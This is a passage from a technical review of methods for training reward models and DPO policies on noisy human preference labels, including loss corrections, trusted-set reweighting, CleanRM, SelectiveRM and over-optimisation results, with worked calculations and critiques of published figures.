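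The loss also falls without limit as d grows. At ε = 0.25, it is −1.45 when d is 3 and about −5 when d is 10. A network that can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones, can keep lowering the loss by inflating its scores. Training therefore needs early stopping or a limit on the size of the scores.

The correction also increases variance. For a given d, the corrected losses for the two possible labels differ by d/(1 − 2ε), while the ordinary losses differ by d. This multiplies the variance due to label noise by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at an error rate of 20%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%.

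The developer must know ε, too. Suppose the developer mistakes a disagreement rate of 25% for the error rate, which is actually 15%. When everyone would prefer the same answer on reflection, 85% of labels favour it. The correction implicitly estimates the clean preference as

(0.85 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.2

which isn't a probability. For such pairs, even unlimited data would push the score difference towards infinity. A single rate is also a poor description of HH-RLHF, given that the share of labels matching GPT-4's varies from 16% to 96% with preference strength.

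### Two models that check each other

Filtering during training makes circularity worse if the model chooses its own data. If it starts with a wrong rule, it will give low losses to the pairs that fit the rule, keep those pairs and learn the rule more firmly. *Two Minds Better Than One* tries to prevent this with collaborative reward modelling, which trains two reward models side by side.

For each batch, both models compute σ(d) for every pair. Each model selects the pairs with the highest values, and the other model trains on them. By default, the share kept is one minus the estimated noise rate, so with 20% noise and a batch of ten, each model selects eight pairs for the other. Training also moves from pairs with large score differences to harder ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

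The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter language model and three preference datasets, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels reversed at random. The table gives average accuracy over five tests, three of them on RewardBench. (For the standard model, the paper prints averages of 72.44 and 63.40 in the first and last rows, but its five scores average 72.56 and 62.83.)

| Added noise | Standard | Label smoothing | Known-rate correction | Collaborative |
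|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

The known-rate correction improved on the standard model with 20% of labels reversed but did slightly worse with 40%, as one might expect from a 25-fold increase in variance. Its advantage over smoothing was small throughout. Collaborative training performed best at every noise level. Its largest gains over the standard model were on RewardBench after training on HH-RLHF: 11.1 points with no added noise, 10.4 at 20% and 9.9 at 40%.

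Letting each model select its own pairs lowered accuracy on HH-RLHF, which supports the concern about self-selection. Removing the easy-to-hard ordering also lowered accuracy. The share of pairs kept mattered less. Keeping anywhere from 70 to 90% gave competitive results, so the method doesn't need a precise noise estimate.

Like an ensemble, collaboration guards against random mistakes but not against errors that annotators share. If 70% of the labels for some type of pair favour a confident wrong answer, both models will probably learn to prefer it, and each will exclude the correct labels from the other's training data. These experiments added random noise, so they don't test the effect of shared errors.

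### Asking annotators how much better an answer is

Instead of inferring preference strength, developers can ask for it. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 rated comparisons on a seven-level scale, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ways to use such ratings, each with numbers that developers choose by hand:

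- margins, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 in Llama 2
- loss weights, such as 3, 2 and 1 in HelpSteer2
- soft labels, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65

Their alternative learns the numbers from the data. Thresholds divide the possible score differences into seven intervals, one for each rating, and the probability of a rating is

σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual rating.

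With made-up thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, a pair with a score difference of d = 2 has a 35% chance of a +2 rating, 27% of +3, 20% of +1 and 11% of a tie. The annotator prefers the other answer in the remaining 8% or so of cases. A +1 rating pulls the score difference towards 1 and a +2 rating towards 2.25, the midpoints of their intervals, and only the top rating keeps pushing the scores apart. A rating of "slightly better" can therefore shrink an excessive gap, which neither a margin nor a weight can do.

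Training fits the reward model and the thresholds together, so the scores and thresholds can grow without limit. If the model has placed every training pair in the correct interval, doubling them all always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this growth by penalising large thresholds.

They compared the methods on three language models and two datasets. Averaged over the six combinations, the overall scores on two reward-model tests were:

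| Use of the rating | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Loss weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The best version of the method, which uses thresholds symmetric around zero, had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Its average advantage of one or two points over the best alternative is suggestive at most, because the ranking of the other methods changed between language models.

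Predicting how strongly an annotator will prefer an answer remains difficult. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model with learned thresholds predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time, against about 14% for guessing among seven levels, and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also report much higher accuracy on validation data, about 55% exact and 85% within one level. Fitting thresholds to a finished reward model gave at most 16.1% exact predictions, so the benefit seems to require learning the thresholds and the reward model together.

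Compared with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, learned thresholds reduced the number of errors on RewardBench by 35% and the average score gap in those errors by 87%. The second figure is hard to interpret because penalising the thresholds also limits the scale of the scores, and a model with smaller scores has smaller gaps even if they are just as large relative to its scale.

Afsharrad and colleagues found that the method still worked well when they corrupted the ratings. Shifting every rating by one level had almost no effect, but such a shift mostly leaves the winner unchanged. Replacing 25% of ratings with random ones also did no visible harm. However, only three of the seven levels favour the other answer, so this reverses the winner in about 11% of pairs, far fewer than the 25% in the usual label-flipping experiments. An annotator fooled by a confident wrong answer may well rate it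 "significantly better", in which case the rating makes the error worse.

### Estimating who is reliable

Error rates also differ between annotators. If several annotators have labelled some of the same pairs, developers can estimate each annotator's error rate without knowing any of the right answers. The approach dates to 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene applied it to doctors assessing the same patients.

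Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3 make independent errors, each with their own error rate e, and let c = 1 − 2e. If A₁₂ is the share of pairs on which annotators 1 and 2 agree, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂

The other two combinations give similar equations, and solving all three yields

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 81.5% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 68%, and 2 and 3 on 64%, then c₁ is 0.9 and annotator 1 has an error rate of 5%. The same calculation gives 15% for annotator 2 and 30% for annotator 3.

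When both answers are equally likely to be better beforehand, the best way to combine the votes is to weight each by log((1 − e)/e), where e is the annotator's error rate. The weights here are 2.94, 1.73 and 0.85, so annotator 1 narrowly outvotes the other two combined. If both disagree with annotator 1, the probability that annotator 1 is right is 59%, which can serve as a soft label. For a pair that only one annotator has labelled, the soft label would be 0.95, 0.85 or 0.70 for annotators 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

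The estimates require pairs labeled by more than one labeler, and most preference pairs have only one label. Labelers only need to share a subset of pairs, like the common pool of questions that OpenAI gave its summarisation labelers. But with 100 shared pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, which is large when comparing rates of 64% and 68%.

Independence between annotators' errors is a stronger requirement. Two annotators who both fall for confident wrong answers will agree more often and appear more reliable, while a careful third annotator who disagrees with them will appear less reliable. Someone may also be reliable on cooking questions and poor on code, which a single error rate per person doesn't capture. When OpenAI left out labels from the workers who agreed least with its researchers, the reward model didn't improve, so even a reasonable reliability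 score may not identify labels whose removal would improve training.

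## How can a small trusted set decide what each example counts for?

If 70% of annotators choose a confident wrong answer, their labels alone don't show that the other 30% are right, but a few hundred carefully checked pairs can. Although such a trusted set is usually too small to train a good reward model, developers can use it to test whether a training example makes the model better or worse, and weight the example accordingly.

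### The two-level problem

Let wᵢ be the weight of training example i, ℓᵢ(θ) its loss under a reward model with parameters θ, and L(θ) the average loss on the trusted set. The problem is to

choose w ≥ 0 to minimise L(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The inner level is ordinary weighted training. The outer level adjusts the example weights, which affect the loss on the trusted set only by changing the trained model. Trial and error is impractical because each of the 150,000 pairs has its own weight, and testing a change to one weight would take a full training run.

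The usual shortcut looks only one training step ahead. With a step size of η, and gᵢ for the gradient of example i's loss, the step leads to

θ′ = θ − η Σ wᵢ gᵢ

By the chain rule, the effect of weight i on the trusted loss after the step is

∂L(θ′)/∂wᵢ = −η gᵢ · G

where G is the gradient of the trusted loss at θ′. When gᵢ and G point in similar directions, their product is positive, so raising the weight lowers the trusted loss. When they point in opposite directions, the example should lose weight.

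Suppose a reward model has one parameter and scores an answer at θ if it contains useful advice and at 0 if it doesn't. One training pair has a correct label that favours the answer with advice, so its score difference is θ. The other is the study question, whose label favours "That's a tough one.", so its difference is −θ. The trusted set has one pair, which also favours advice. At θ = 0, the gradients for the three pairs are −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. With equal weights, the gradients of the two training pairs cancel and the model learns nothing. The table shows the same training step repeated from θ = 0 after each update of the weights, with a step size of 1 for the model and 2 for the weights.

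| Weight updates | Correct pair | Study question | θ after the step | Trusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.348 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.291 |

The third update would make the study question's weight negative, so the rule sets it to zero.

The same rule can work even when most labels are wrong. If seven of ten training pairs were mislabelled, each update would raise each correct pair's weight and lower each mislabelled pair's weight by the same amount. The correct pairs would together outweigh the mislabelled ones once their weights passed 1.4 and the others fell below 0.6. Unlike the loss alone, the rule can also separate mislabelled pairs from difficult ones, because learning from a difficult but correctly labelled pair should help on similar trusted pairs.

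### DORM: weights for whole datasets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, combine a trusted set with the kind of internal quality signal that the data themselves provide. Their reward model predicts ratings of single answers on 12 attributes and then combines them into one score. To get initial weights, they run the model several times on each example with random parts of the network switched off. The variance of the predictions, u, measures uncertainty. The disagreement, q, is the distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The initial weight is

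w⁰ = e^(u − γq)

where γ sets how much disagreement counts.

With γ = 1 and a label of 1, if five runs predict 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, the predictions are close together but far from the label, and the weight is 0.007. If they predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is still 3 but the weight is 4.5. The formula therefore gives more weight to examples with uncertain predictions, on the theory that training on them improves the model most, but it would also give more weight to a random label on an ambiguous answer.

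The trusted set then refines these weights, with a penalty of β(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)² for moving away from the initial ones. To avoid differentiating through training, DORM trains two copies of the reward model. One copy, u, learns only from the weighted data, and the other, θ, learns from the weighted data and the trusted set. (This u is a set of parameters, not the uncertainty above.) Each weight changes in proportion to

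α(ℓᵢ(u) − ℓᵢ(θ)) − 2β(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)

where α sets how much the training loss counts. An example gains weight if learning from the trusted set makes it easier to fit. If θ were one small step from u along the trusted set's gradient, the difference in losses would be proportional to gᵢ · G, so this is the one-step rule in another form.

On RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with versions that left parts out:

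| Weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.3% |
| Initial weights only | 86.4% |
| Trusted set only | 89.1% |
| Both | 90.2% |

The two versions that did not use the 3,500 trusted examples to set weights trained on them instead, so the improvement doesn't come from extra examples. In the main comparison, DORM scored 90.5% with a 12-billion-parameter model and 50,000 training examples. (A third comparison, of training costs, lists 91.5%.) Two other groups' models, ArmoRM and InternLM2-20B, scored 90.4% and 90.2% with at least ten times as much data. The paper reports that DORM needs 10 to 40 times less data.

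That saving is hard to attribute to weighting because the models also differ in size, starting point and training method. One 8-billion-parameter model that the paper doesn't list among those trained on large amounts of data scored 89.9%. The five-point gain over unweighted training on the same data is better evidence that weighting helps.

In these experiments, however, DORM gave one weight to each of five datasets rather than to each example, to save computation. The share of HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while that of OffsetBias, a dataset meant to counter common biases in judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The results show that a trusted set can be used to choose a good mixture of datasets, but the experiments didn't test whether it can be used to find wrong labels within a dataset.

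### Following an example's effect through training

The one-step rule judges each example as if training ended right after the model saw it. Later steps can undo or redirect the effect. For plain gradient descent, an example that the model sees once, at step t of k, has a derivative of

∂L/∂wᵢ = −η gᵢ · (I − ηHₜ₊₁) ⋯ (I − ηHₖ) G

Here G is the trusted gradient after step k, I is the identity matrix and each H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at a later step. With one parameter, every bracket is a number. If each is 0.99, 37% of the example's effect remains after 100 more steps. With many parameters, training overwrites the effect quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others, so an example that looks helpful after one step can be harmful after a hundred.

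In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), Hedi Driss, Evan Frick and colleagues apply this longer view by using an existing algorithm to compute the exact derivative through a long stretch of training, including the effects of the AdamW optimiser. They usually divide a pass through the data into 10 or 20 segments. After each segment they differentiate the loss on the trusted set, update the example weights and continue from the current model. At the end of the pass they restart the model but keep the example weights. With 155,577 pairs in batches of 128, each of ten segments lasts about 120 steps.

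Differentiating through the full pass would match the two-level problem more closely, but would update the data weights only once per pass. Splitting the pass into single steps gives the one-step rule again. On 30,000 pairs, single-step weighting did worse than weighting over a longer horizon, and Driss and colleagues suggest that short horizons may explain some earlier disappointing results with data weights.

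Three of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with Hiddenweights and four with Arena, whose votes supplied the training data. Arena's staff also flagged the bot votes and built the chatbot ranking used in later tests. The authors are therefore not independent of the data they use to evaluate their method.

### From general votes to science and code

In the main test, Driss and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model on all 155,577 Arena votes, which cover every kind of prompt. The trusted set had 6,796 pairs about maths, science and code. People with relevant degrees or software experience had labelled some of these pairs, and others contained one correct and one incorrect solution.

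On another 6,796 pairs of the same kind, the unweighted model had a loss of 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 it would get by scoring all answers equally. Weighting reduced the loss to 0.557, which is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the preferred answers from 51.5% to 57.3%.

As with calibrated accuracy, the loss can improve without the model picking the better answer more often. If the model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, shrinking every score difference from 3 points to 0.85 lowers the loss from 0.95 to 0.61. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more accurate confidence.

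The paper also compares weighting with three methods that estimate how much each training example helps on the trusted set and keep only the highest-scoring examples. The best of these, TRAK, had a loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for weighting. (The 0.557 figure comes from a separate experiment with the same data and target, presumably with different settings.) Weighting also had the lowest loss on three other training pools, by 0.025 to 0.033.

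Strict selection did a great deal of harm. When the three methods kept only 10% of the pairs, their losses ranged from 1.02 to 1.76, far worse than scoring every answer equally. The paper's main text says that the selected preferences drifted towards longer answers, but its appendix measures a drift towards shorter ones:

| Pairs kept | Label favours the shorter answer |
|---|---|
| All | 40.3% |
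| Random 10% | 39.9% |
| Best 10% by TRAK | 45.3% |
| Best 10% by influence functions | 57.2% |
| Best 10% by TracIn | 80.6% |

According to the main text, the resulting models gave low probabilities to preferences for longer answers, which also fits the appendix better. Driss and colleagues caution that the audit doesn't show length caused the high losses. At 90% retention, the proportions were nearly back to normal and the losses were between 0.619 and 0.643.

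Developers who have trusted pairs could also add them to the training data. To test this, Driss and colleagues combined 33,000 Arena votes with varying numbers of the science and code pairs. At every budget, setting aside 250 pairs to guide the weights and training on the rest gave the lowest test loss. Weighting therefore improved on direct training alone, and a small trusted set was enough to guide it. However, an error that affects 1% of pairs would appear only two or three times among 250, so a set this small provides little information about rare errors.

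### Bots and machine-made labels

Two further tests used 3,000 Arena votes on difficult, specialised prompts as the trusted set and 547 similar votes as the test set. One training set mixed 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity with between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary votes. Without weighting, the flagged votes could raise the test loss, especially when they made up a large share of the data. Weighting restored performance in almost every mixture. The weighting method was not given Arena's flags, but the weights of the flagged votes fell as it learned.

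In the other test, Gemini 3 Flash relabelled Arena pairs and agreed with the original human labels 68% of the time. Without weights, a reward model trained on 45,000 human labels beat both one trained on 110,000 Gemini labels and one trained on the two sets combined. With weights, the combined set did best. The trusted set also came from Arena voters, so where those voters are usually wrong, a correct Gemini label would have counted against Gemini.

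The weights can overfit the trusted set. When all 155,577 votes were weighted to fit the 3,000 specialised ones, the first few weight updates lowered the test loss, but further updates lowered only the loss on the trusted set. Something similar happened in the larger bot mixtures. Such overfitting is unsurprising when 3,000 pairs determine more than 100,000 weights. Driss and colleagues kept another 100 examples to decide when to stop, so their method needs trusted data for this as well as for setting the weights.

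### Predicting weights for new examples

Learning one weight per example also leaves developers without weights for data that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore train a rule that predicts the weight from the text:

weight = log(1 + e^(a · φ + b))

A fixed OpenAI embedding model produces the 4,608 numbers in the vector φ from the prompt and the two answers. The rule has 4,609 parameters regardless of the dataset's size. On about 45,000 pairs, it gave losses comparable to those from individual weights.

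The rule adds up separate contributions from the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. It could learn to give less weight to labels that favour dismissive replies such as "That's a tough one.", since these can be identified from the answers alone. But it has no term for how well an answer fits its prompt, so it has no direct way to distinguish 51 as a correct answer to 17 × 3 from 51 as a wrong answer to 17 × 4. This simple rule did about as well as individual weights, which suggests that much of the gain on science and code came from emphasising useful kinds of text, and less from finding individual wrong labels.

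Learning the weights takes the most compute, but a developer can do it with a small model. Driss and colleagues learned weights with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them unchanged to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 45,000 Arena votes and 5,000 science and code pairs. At every size, the weighted model had a lower test loss than the unweighted one. The text-based rule still helped when they applied it to the full set of Arena votes, about 3.5 times as many as they had used to learn it. They transferred the rule only within one family of language models and one source of votes, so it is unknown whether it would help with a different population of annotators.

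### Weighting for something other than the loss

The trusted objective can be any differentiable measure of the finished model, not just a loss on labelled pairs, because the derivative with respect to each weight depends on the objective only through the objective's gradient at the end of the segment. Driss and colleagues tried chatbot rankings as the objective. They averaged the reward model's scores for each chatbot's answers and compared the resulting order with Arena's, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical.

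| Training loss | Target for the weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None | 0.541 |
| Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry | 0.565 |
| Bradley-Terry | Ranking | 0.625 |
| Ranking | None | 0.325 |

The ranking objective worked best as a guide for the weights, but training directly on it did worst, perhaps because a ranking of chatbots gives little information about which of two particular answers is better. Over nine further splits, each with a different group of chatbots held out, the median correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with the ordinary target and 0.95 with the ranking target. A text-based rule learned from 50,000 pairs raised the correlation on 92,000 pairs from 0.648 to 0.915, close to the 0.925 achieved with individual weights.

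A reward model can rank chatbots well on average and still misjudge many individual answers, because errors unrelated to which chatbot wrote the answer cancel out. These results therefore show that weights can serve a chosen objective. They are weaker evidence of how the reward model would work as a training signal, because training pushes a policy toward the individual answers that the reward model overrates.

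### What can a trusted set achieve in theory?

Driss and colleagues also prove that choosing training examples can work better than training on everything and then fine-tuning on the trusted set. Their simplified setting uses a linear model whose inputs have two relevant features and many weak irrelevant ones. Half the training labels are correct, and the rest share a small systematic error. A model trained on all the examples learns this error, and more data only makes that more certain. The trusted set is too small for fine-tuning to remove the error fully.

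If an ideal procedure instead searches all training subsets of a given size (less than half the data) for the one that gives the lowest loss on the trusted set, its error goes to zero as the training data grow. Majority votes and ensembles can't correct this kind of shared error. Four trusted examples are enough for the proof because only two features matter. The result depends on having many correctly labelled examples and a perfect search, and Driss and colleagues don't claim that their gradient method finds the best subset.

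### CleanRM: correcting labels at individual rates

A non-negative weight can silence a wrong label but can't reverse it. CleanRM, also from October 2026, uses the trusted set to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and then corrects the loss. It applies to single answers with a rating of good (1) or bad (0). For an answer x, let μ be the chance that a truly good answer gets a bad rating, and ν the chance that a truly bad one gets a good rating. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses for ratings of 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

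for an observed 1: [ (1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀ ] / (1 − μ − ν)

for an observed 0: [ (1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁ ] / (1 − μ − ν)

When μ and ν are equal and constant across answers, this is the known-rate correction. Pan and colleagues prove that, for every answer, the expected corrected loss equals the loss with the true rating, provided that μ + ν is below 1 for every answer and the formula uses the true rates.

The correction is biased when the rates are wrong. Suppose the true values are μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, but a developer uses 0.2 for both. On average, a bad answer then contributes 0.83ℓ₀ + 0.17ℓ₁, as if it had a 17% chance of being good.

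To estimate the rates, CleanRM trains a small network that predicts μ and ν from the text. For each noisy rating r, it calculates a corrected rating of

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

which averages to the true rating if the rates are right. It then uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of points to another. Matching a noisy example to a trusted one costs more if their texts have distant embeddings or if the corrected and trusted ratings differ. The network adjusts its rates to reduce the total cost. The aim is for the corrected ratings to resemble the trusted ratings of similar answers.

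It is less clear how this determines both rates. Suppose 60% of the noisy ratings in a group of similar answers are good, but only 40% of the trusted ones are. Setting ν to 0.33 and μ to 0 would explain the gap, but so would 0.40 and 0.10, or 0.47 and 0.20. Pan and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true rates, but the proof assumes that the corrected ratings match the true ones separately among good answers and among bad ones. The noisy ratings don't reveal which answers are good and which are bad.

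Another problem with the printed cost is that, if squared error measures the difference between corrected and trusted ratings, the total cost is lowest when the network predicts no errors. Correction never lowers a rating of 1 or raises a rating of 0. Since the trusted ratings are all 0 or 1, non-zero error rates can only leave the corrected ratings unchanged or move them further from the trusted ones. The working method presumably avoids this through an implementation detail, such as rescaling costs within each batch.

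### SelectiveRM: filtering without trusted labels

SelectiveRM, which many of the same researchers published in May 2026, also uses optimal transport, but matches the noisy ratings to the reward model's own predictions. It again looks for the closest matches, combining the distance between texts with the difference in ratings. It has to match only a share κ of the ratings, and the rest have no effect on that update. Suppose four similar answers have ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.8 for all of them. The squared error is 0.04 for each rating of 1 and 0.64 for the 0, so with κ at 0.75 the method leaves out the 0.

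The best κ was roughly one minus the noise rate, so developers need some idea of how noisy their data are. They also have to assume that correct ratings agree with the ratings of similar answers more than wrong ratings do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the noise resembles a systematic pattern. They prove an upper limit on the true loss over the examples the method keeps, but the proof requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality. Neither of the losses they suggest, squared error and cross-entropy, obeys it.

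SelectiveRM trains only on noisy ratings and is tested on clean ones. The main text doesn't specify whether the validation ratings, used to choose settings and stop training, were clean. If they were, the method relied indirectly on a trusted set. A later comparison suggests that it doesn't need one. In the CleanRM experiments, Pan and colleagues also corrupted the validation ratings, and SelectiveRM did almost as well as in its own paper, though the simulated noise was different.

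In that comparison, every method learned from the same three datasets. The researchers converted the original ratings to good or bad and treated these labels as the truth. They then reversed some of the labels, and the chance of reversal for each answer depended on another reward model's prediction. Methods with a trusted set received the original ratings for 5% of the training data. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the clean test ratings that each model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average every time.

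| Method | Trusted set | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Meta-Weight-Net, from 2019, is a two-level weighting method. Pan and colleagues compared CleanRM with 20 denoising methods, of which TrainRef was the strongest. SelectiveRM came close to TrainRef without any trusted ratings, so how a method uses clean data matters more here than access to it. CleanRM had the best R² and mean squared error, but several other methods had lower mean absolute error on each dataset.

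Most of CleanRM's improvement came from using a separate error rate for each answer. When Pan and colleagues used a single rate for all answers instead, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. But the simulated noise varied between answers by design, which favoured a method that assumes such variation. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow the same pattern. Both papers also start from the representations of an existing reward model, which may make similar answers easier to identify than an ordinary language model's representations would.

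### Cost, trusted data and assumptions

| Method | Trusted data | Extra computation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORM | 3,500 examples | 3.5 hours per pass instead of 2.4 | Sources differ in quality |
| Driss and colleagues | 250 to 6,796 pairs, plus 100 for stopping | Several passes with derivatives | The trusted set represents the target |
| CleanRM | 5% of the training data | A second network and a matching problem | Similar answers reveal the error rates |
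| SelectiveRM | None for training | A matching problem for each batch | Correct ratings are locally consistent |

Long-horizon weighting is the hardest method to compare on compute. On 77,000 votes, Driss and colleagues' method took four passes and 58 GPU-hours to reach a lower loss than every alternative that used less compute. Their compute figures for the selection methods leave out the search for the best share of data to keep, so the real difference is smaller. A developer who reuses the weights for a larger model needs only one weighted pass at that size.

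CleanRM may need less trusted data than it was given. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback levelled off once it used about 60% of the available trusted ratings, or 3% of the training data. With only a fifth of the trusted ratings and 20% noise, R² was still above 0.47.

The methods differ most when annotators share a mistake. Suppose 70% of bad but confident answers receive a good rating. SelectiveRM would tend to discard the 30% of ratings that are correct. DORM, with one weight per dataset, could only reduce the influence of the whole source. Weights for individual examples could favour the correct minority if the trusted set includes bad but confident answers with correct labels. CleanRM could in principle reverse the majority's effect, since its theorem holds for ν = 0.7 as long as μ is below 0.3, but it would need enough such trusted answers to estimate that rate.

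## How is noisy data handled when no separate reward model is trained?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. It relies on a property of the RLHF objective: for any reward r and KL coefficient β, the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

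r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, which is higher for the answers it has made likelier. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards:

u = β log( π(better) / π₀(better) ) − β log( π(worse) / π₀(worse) )

DPO's loss is −log σ(u), the reward-model loss with u in place of the score difference d. Each pair pushes u up with a force of 1 − σ(u), so wrong labels again push hardest once the model has learned the general pattern. For the study question, a reward model would learn to score "That's a tough one." highly, while DPO makes the policy more likely to write it.

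Noise shrinks preferences in the same way. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the best u for a pair is log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of recorded labels that favour the first answer. Suppose careful annotators would favour it 90% of the time and β is 0.1. With clean labels, the DPO optimum raises the odds of the first answer against the second by a factor of 3.5 billion, equivalent to an increase of about 25% on each of 100 tokens. Reversing a quarter of the labels reduces that factor to about 4,800, so the policy has to change less.

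### Over-optimisation in direct methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two variants: IPO, which pulls u towards a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops pushing u once it reaches a threshold. They ran each method with seven values of the KL coefficient. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the dataset.

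With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a weak KL constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. They hadn't been trained on any pair twice by then, so repeating the same wrong labels can't explain the decline.

The smallest policy over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger reward model delays over-optimisation, but a larger policy hardly changes where it begins. In DPO one network is both the policy and the reward model, so the benefit of a larger network here is consistent with their result.

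Rafailov and colleagues treated the win rate as the gold reward and fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and this β is a fitted constant. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about as well as the curve, so the data don't show which of these two shapes is better.

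Answer length was an obvious possible cause of the over-optimisation, because DPO tends to exaggerate annotators' preference for longer answers. Adding a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter policy's loss changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the policy still over-optimised, perhaps more than before. At low KL divergence, the corrected policy did worse than the uncorrected one.

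### What disappears with the reward model

A preference loss constrains only the answers that annotators compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the starting policy gives equally often. One label ranks A above B, another ranks B above A, and nobody has compared C with either. The loss is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards, which here means that the policy gives them equally often. This is true of a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B, but it can also be true of one that almost always answers C. Random errors produce contradictory labels like these, which can let DPO shift towards an answer that nobody has judged.

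Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this drift in a toy experiment with one preference between two paths through a small tree. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths outside the preference data.

A reward model trained on the contradictory labels couldn't score C reliably either. But developers could inspect its scores before training a policy, compare them across an ensemble, or reuse the model for best-of-N sampling. With DPO, any data weights act directly on the policy, and there is no separate reward model to check or reuse. Developers can still calculate the implicit reward of any answer, but among policies of the same size, the accuracy of that reward on preference pairs had little or no relation to win rate.

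DPO also usually trains on a fixed set of answers, without generating new ones, so its loss provides no direct evidence of how good the policy's new answers are. The story-writing policies of Raychev and colleagues were an exception, because a judge compared new stories throughout training. In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's new answers, and developers can send a sample of them to annotators.

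### Robust DPO

Robust DPO, from 2024, applies the known-rate correction for reward models to the implicit reward difference. With an error rate of ε, the loss becomes

−log σ(u) − εu / (1 − 2ε)

As with a reward model, the developer has to know ε, and the loss has no lower limit. But fitting individual labels too closely now moves the policy itself further from its starting point, instead of only inflating the reward model's scores.

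### Learning weights without clean labels

Qu and colleagues start from what ideal weights would do. If labels for the first answer have weight g₊ and labels for the second have weight g₋, the best u becomes

log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( g₊ / g₋ )

Weights can therefore restore the clean preference if their ratio equals the clean odds divided by the recorded odds. If the clean preference is 90% and the recorded one is 70%, the ratio is 9 / 2.33, or about 3.9. Even if annotators' errors reduce the recorded preference to 34%, a ratio of about 17.5 restores the original 90%. Qu and colleagues prove that an ideal two-level procedure finds these ratios. However, the outer level needs clean labels, and the weights must be free to differ for every pair and label.

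Their practical method, PACMR-DPO, needs no clean labels. A small network takes u and the sum of the two implicit rewards, and outputs two numbers, a and b, which give the pair a weight of σ(au + b). Since a starts at 1 and b at 0, the weight is initially σ(u), and the force from a pair is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). A pair that the policy gets wrong by 3 points initially exerts a force of 0.045, compared with 0.95 without the weight. A difficult but correctly labelled pair loses influence in the same way.

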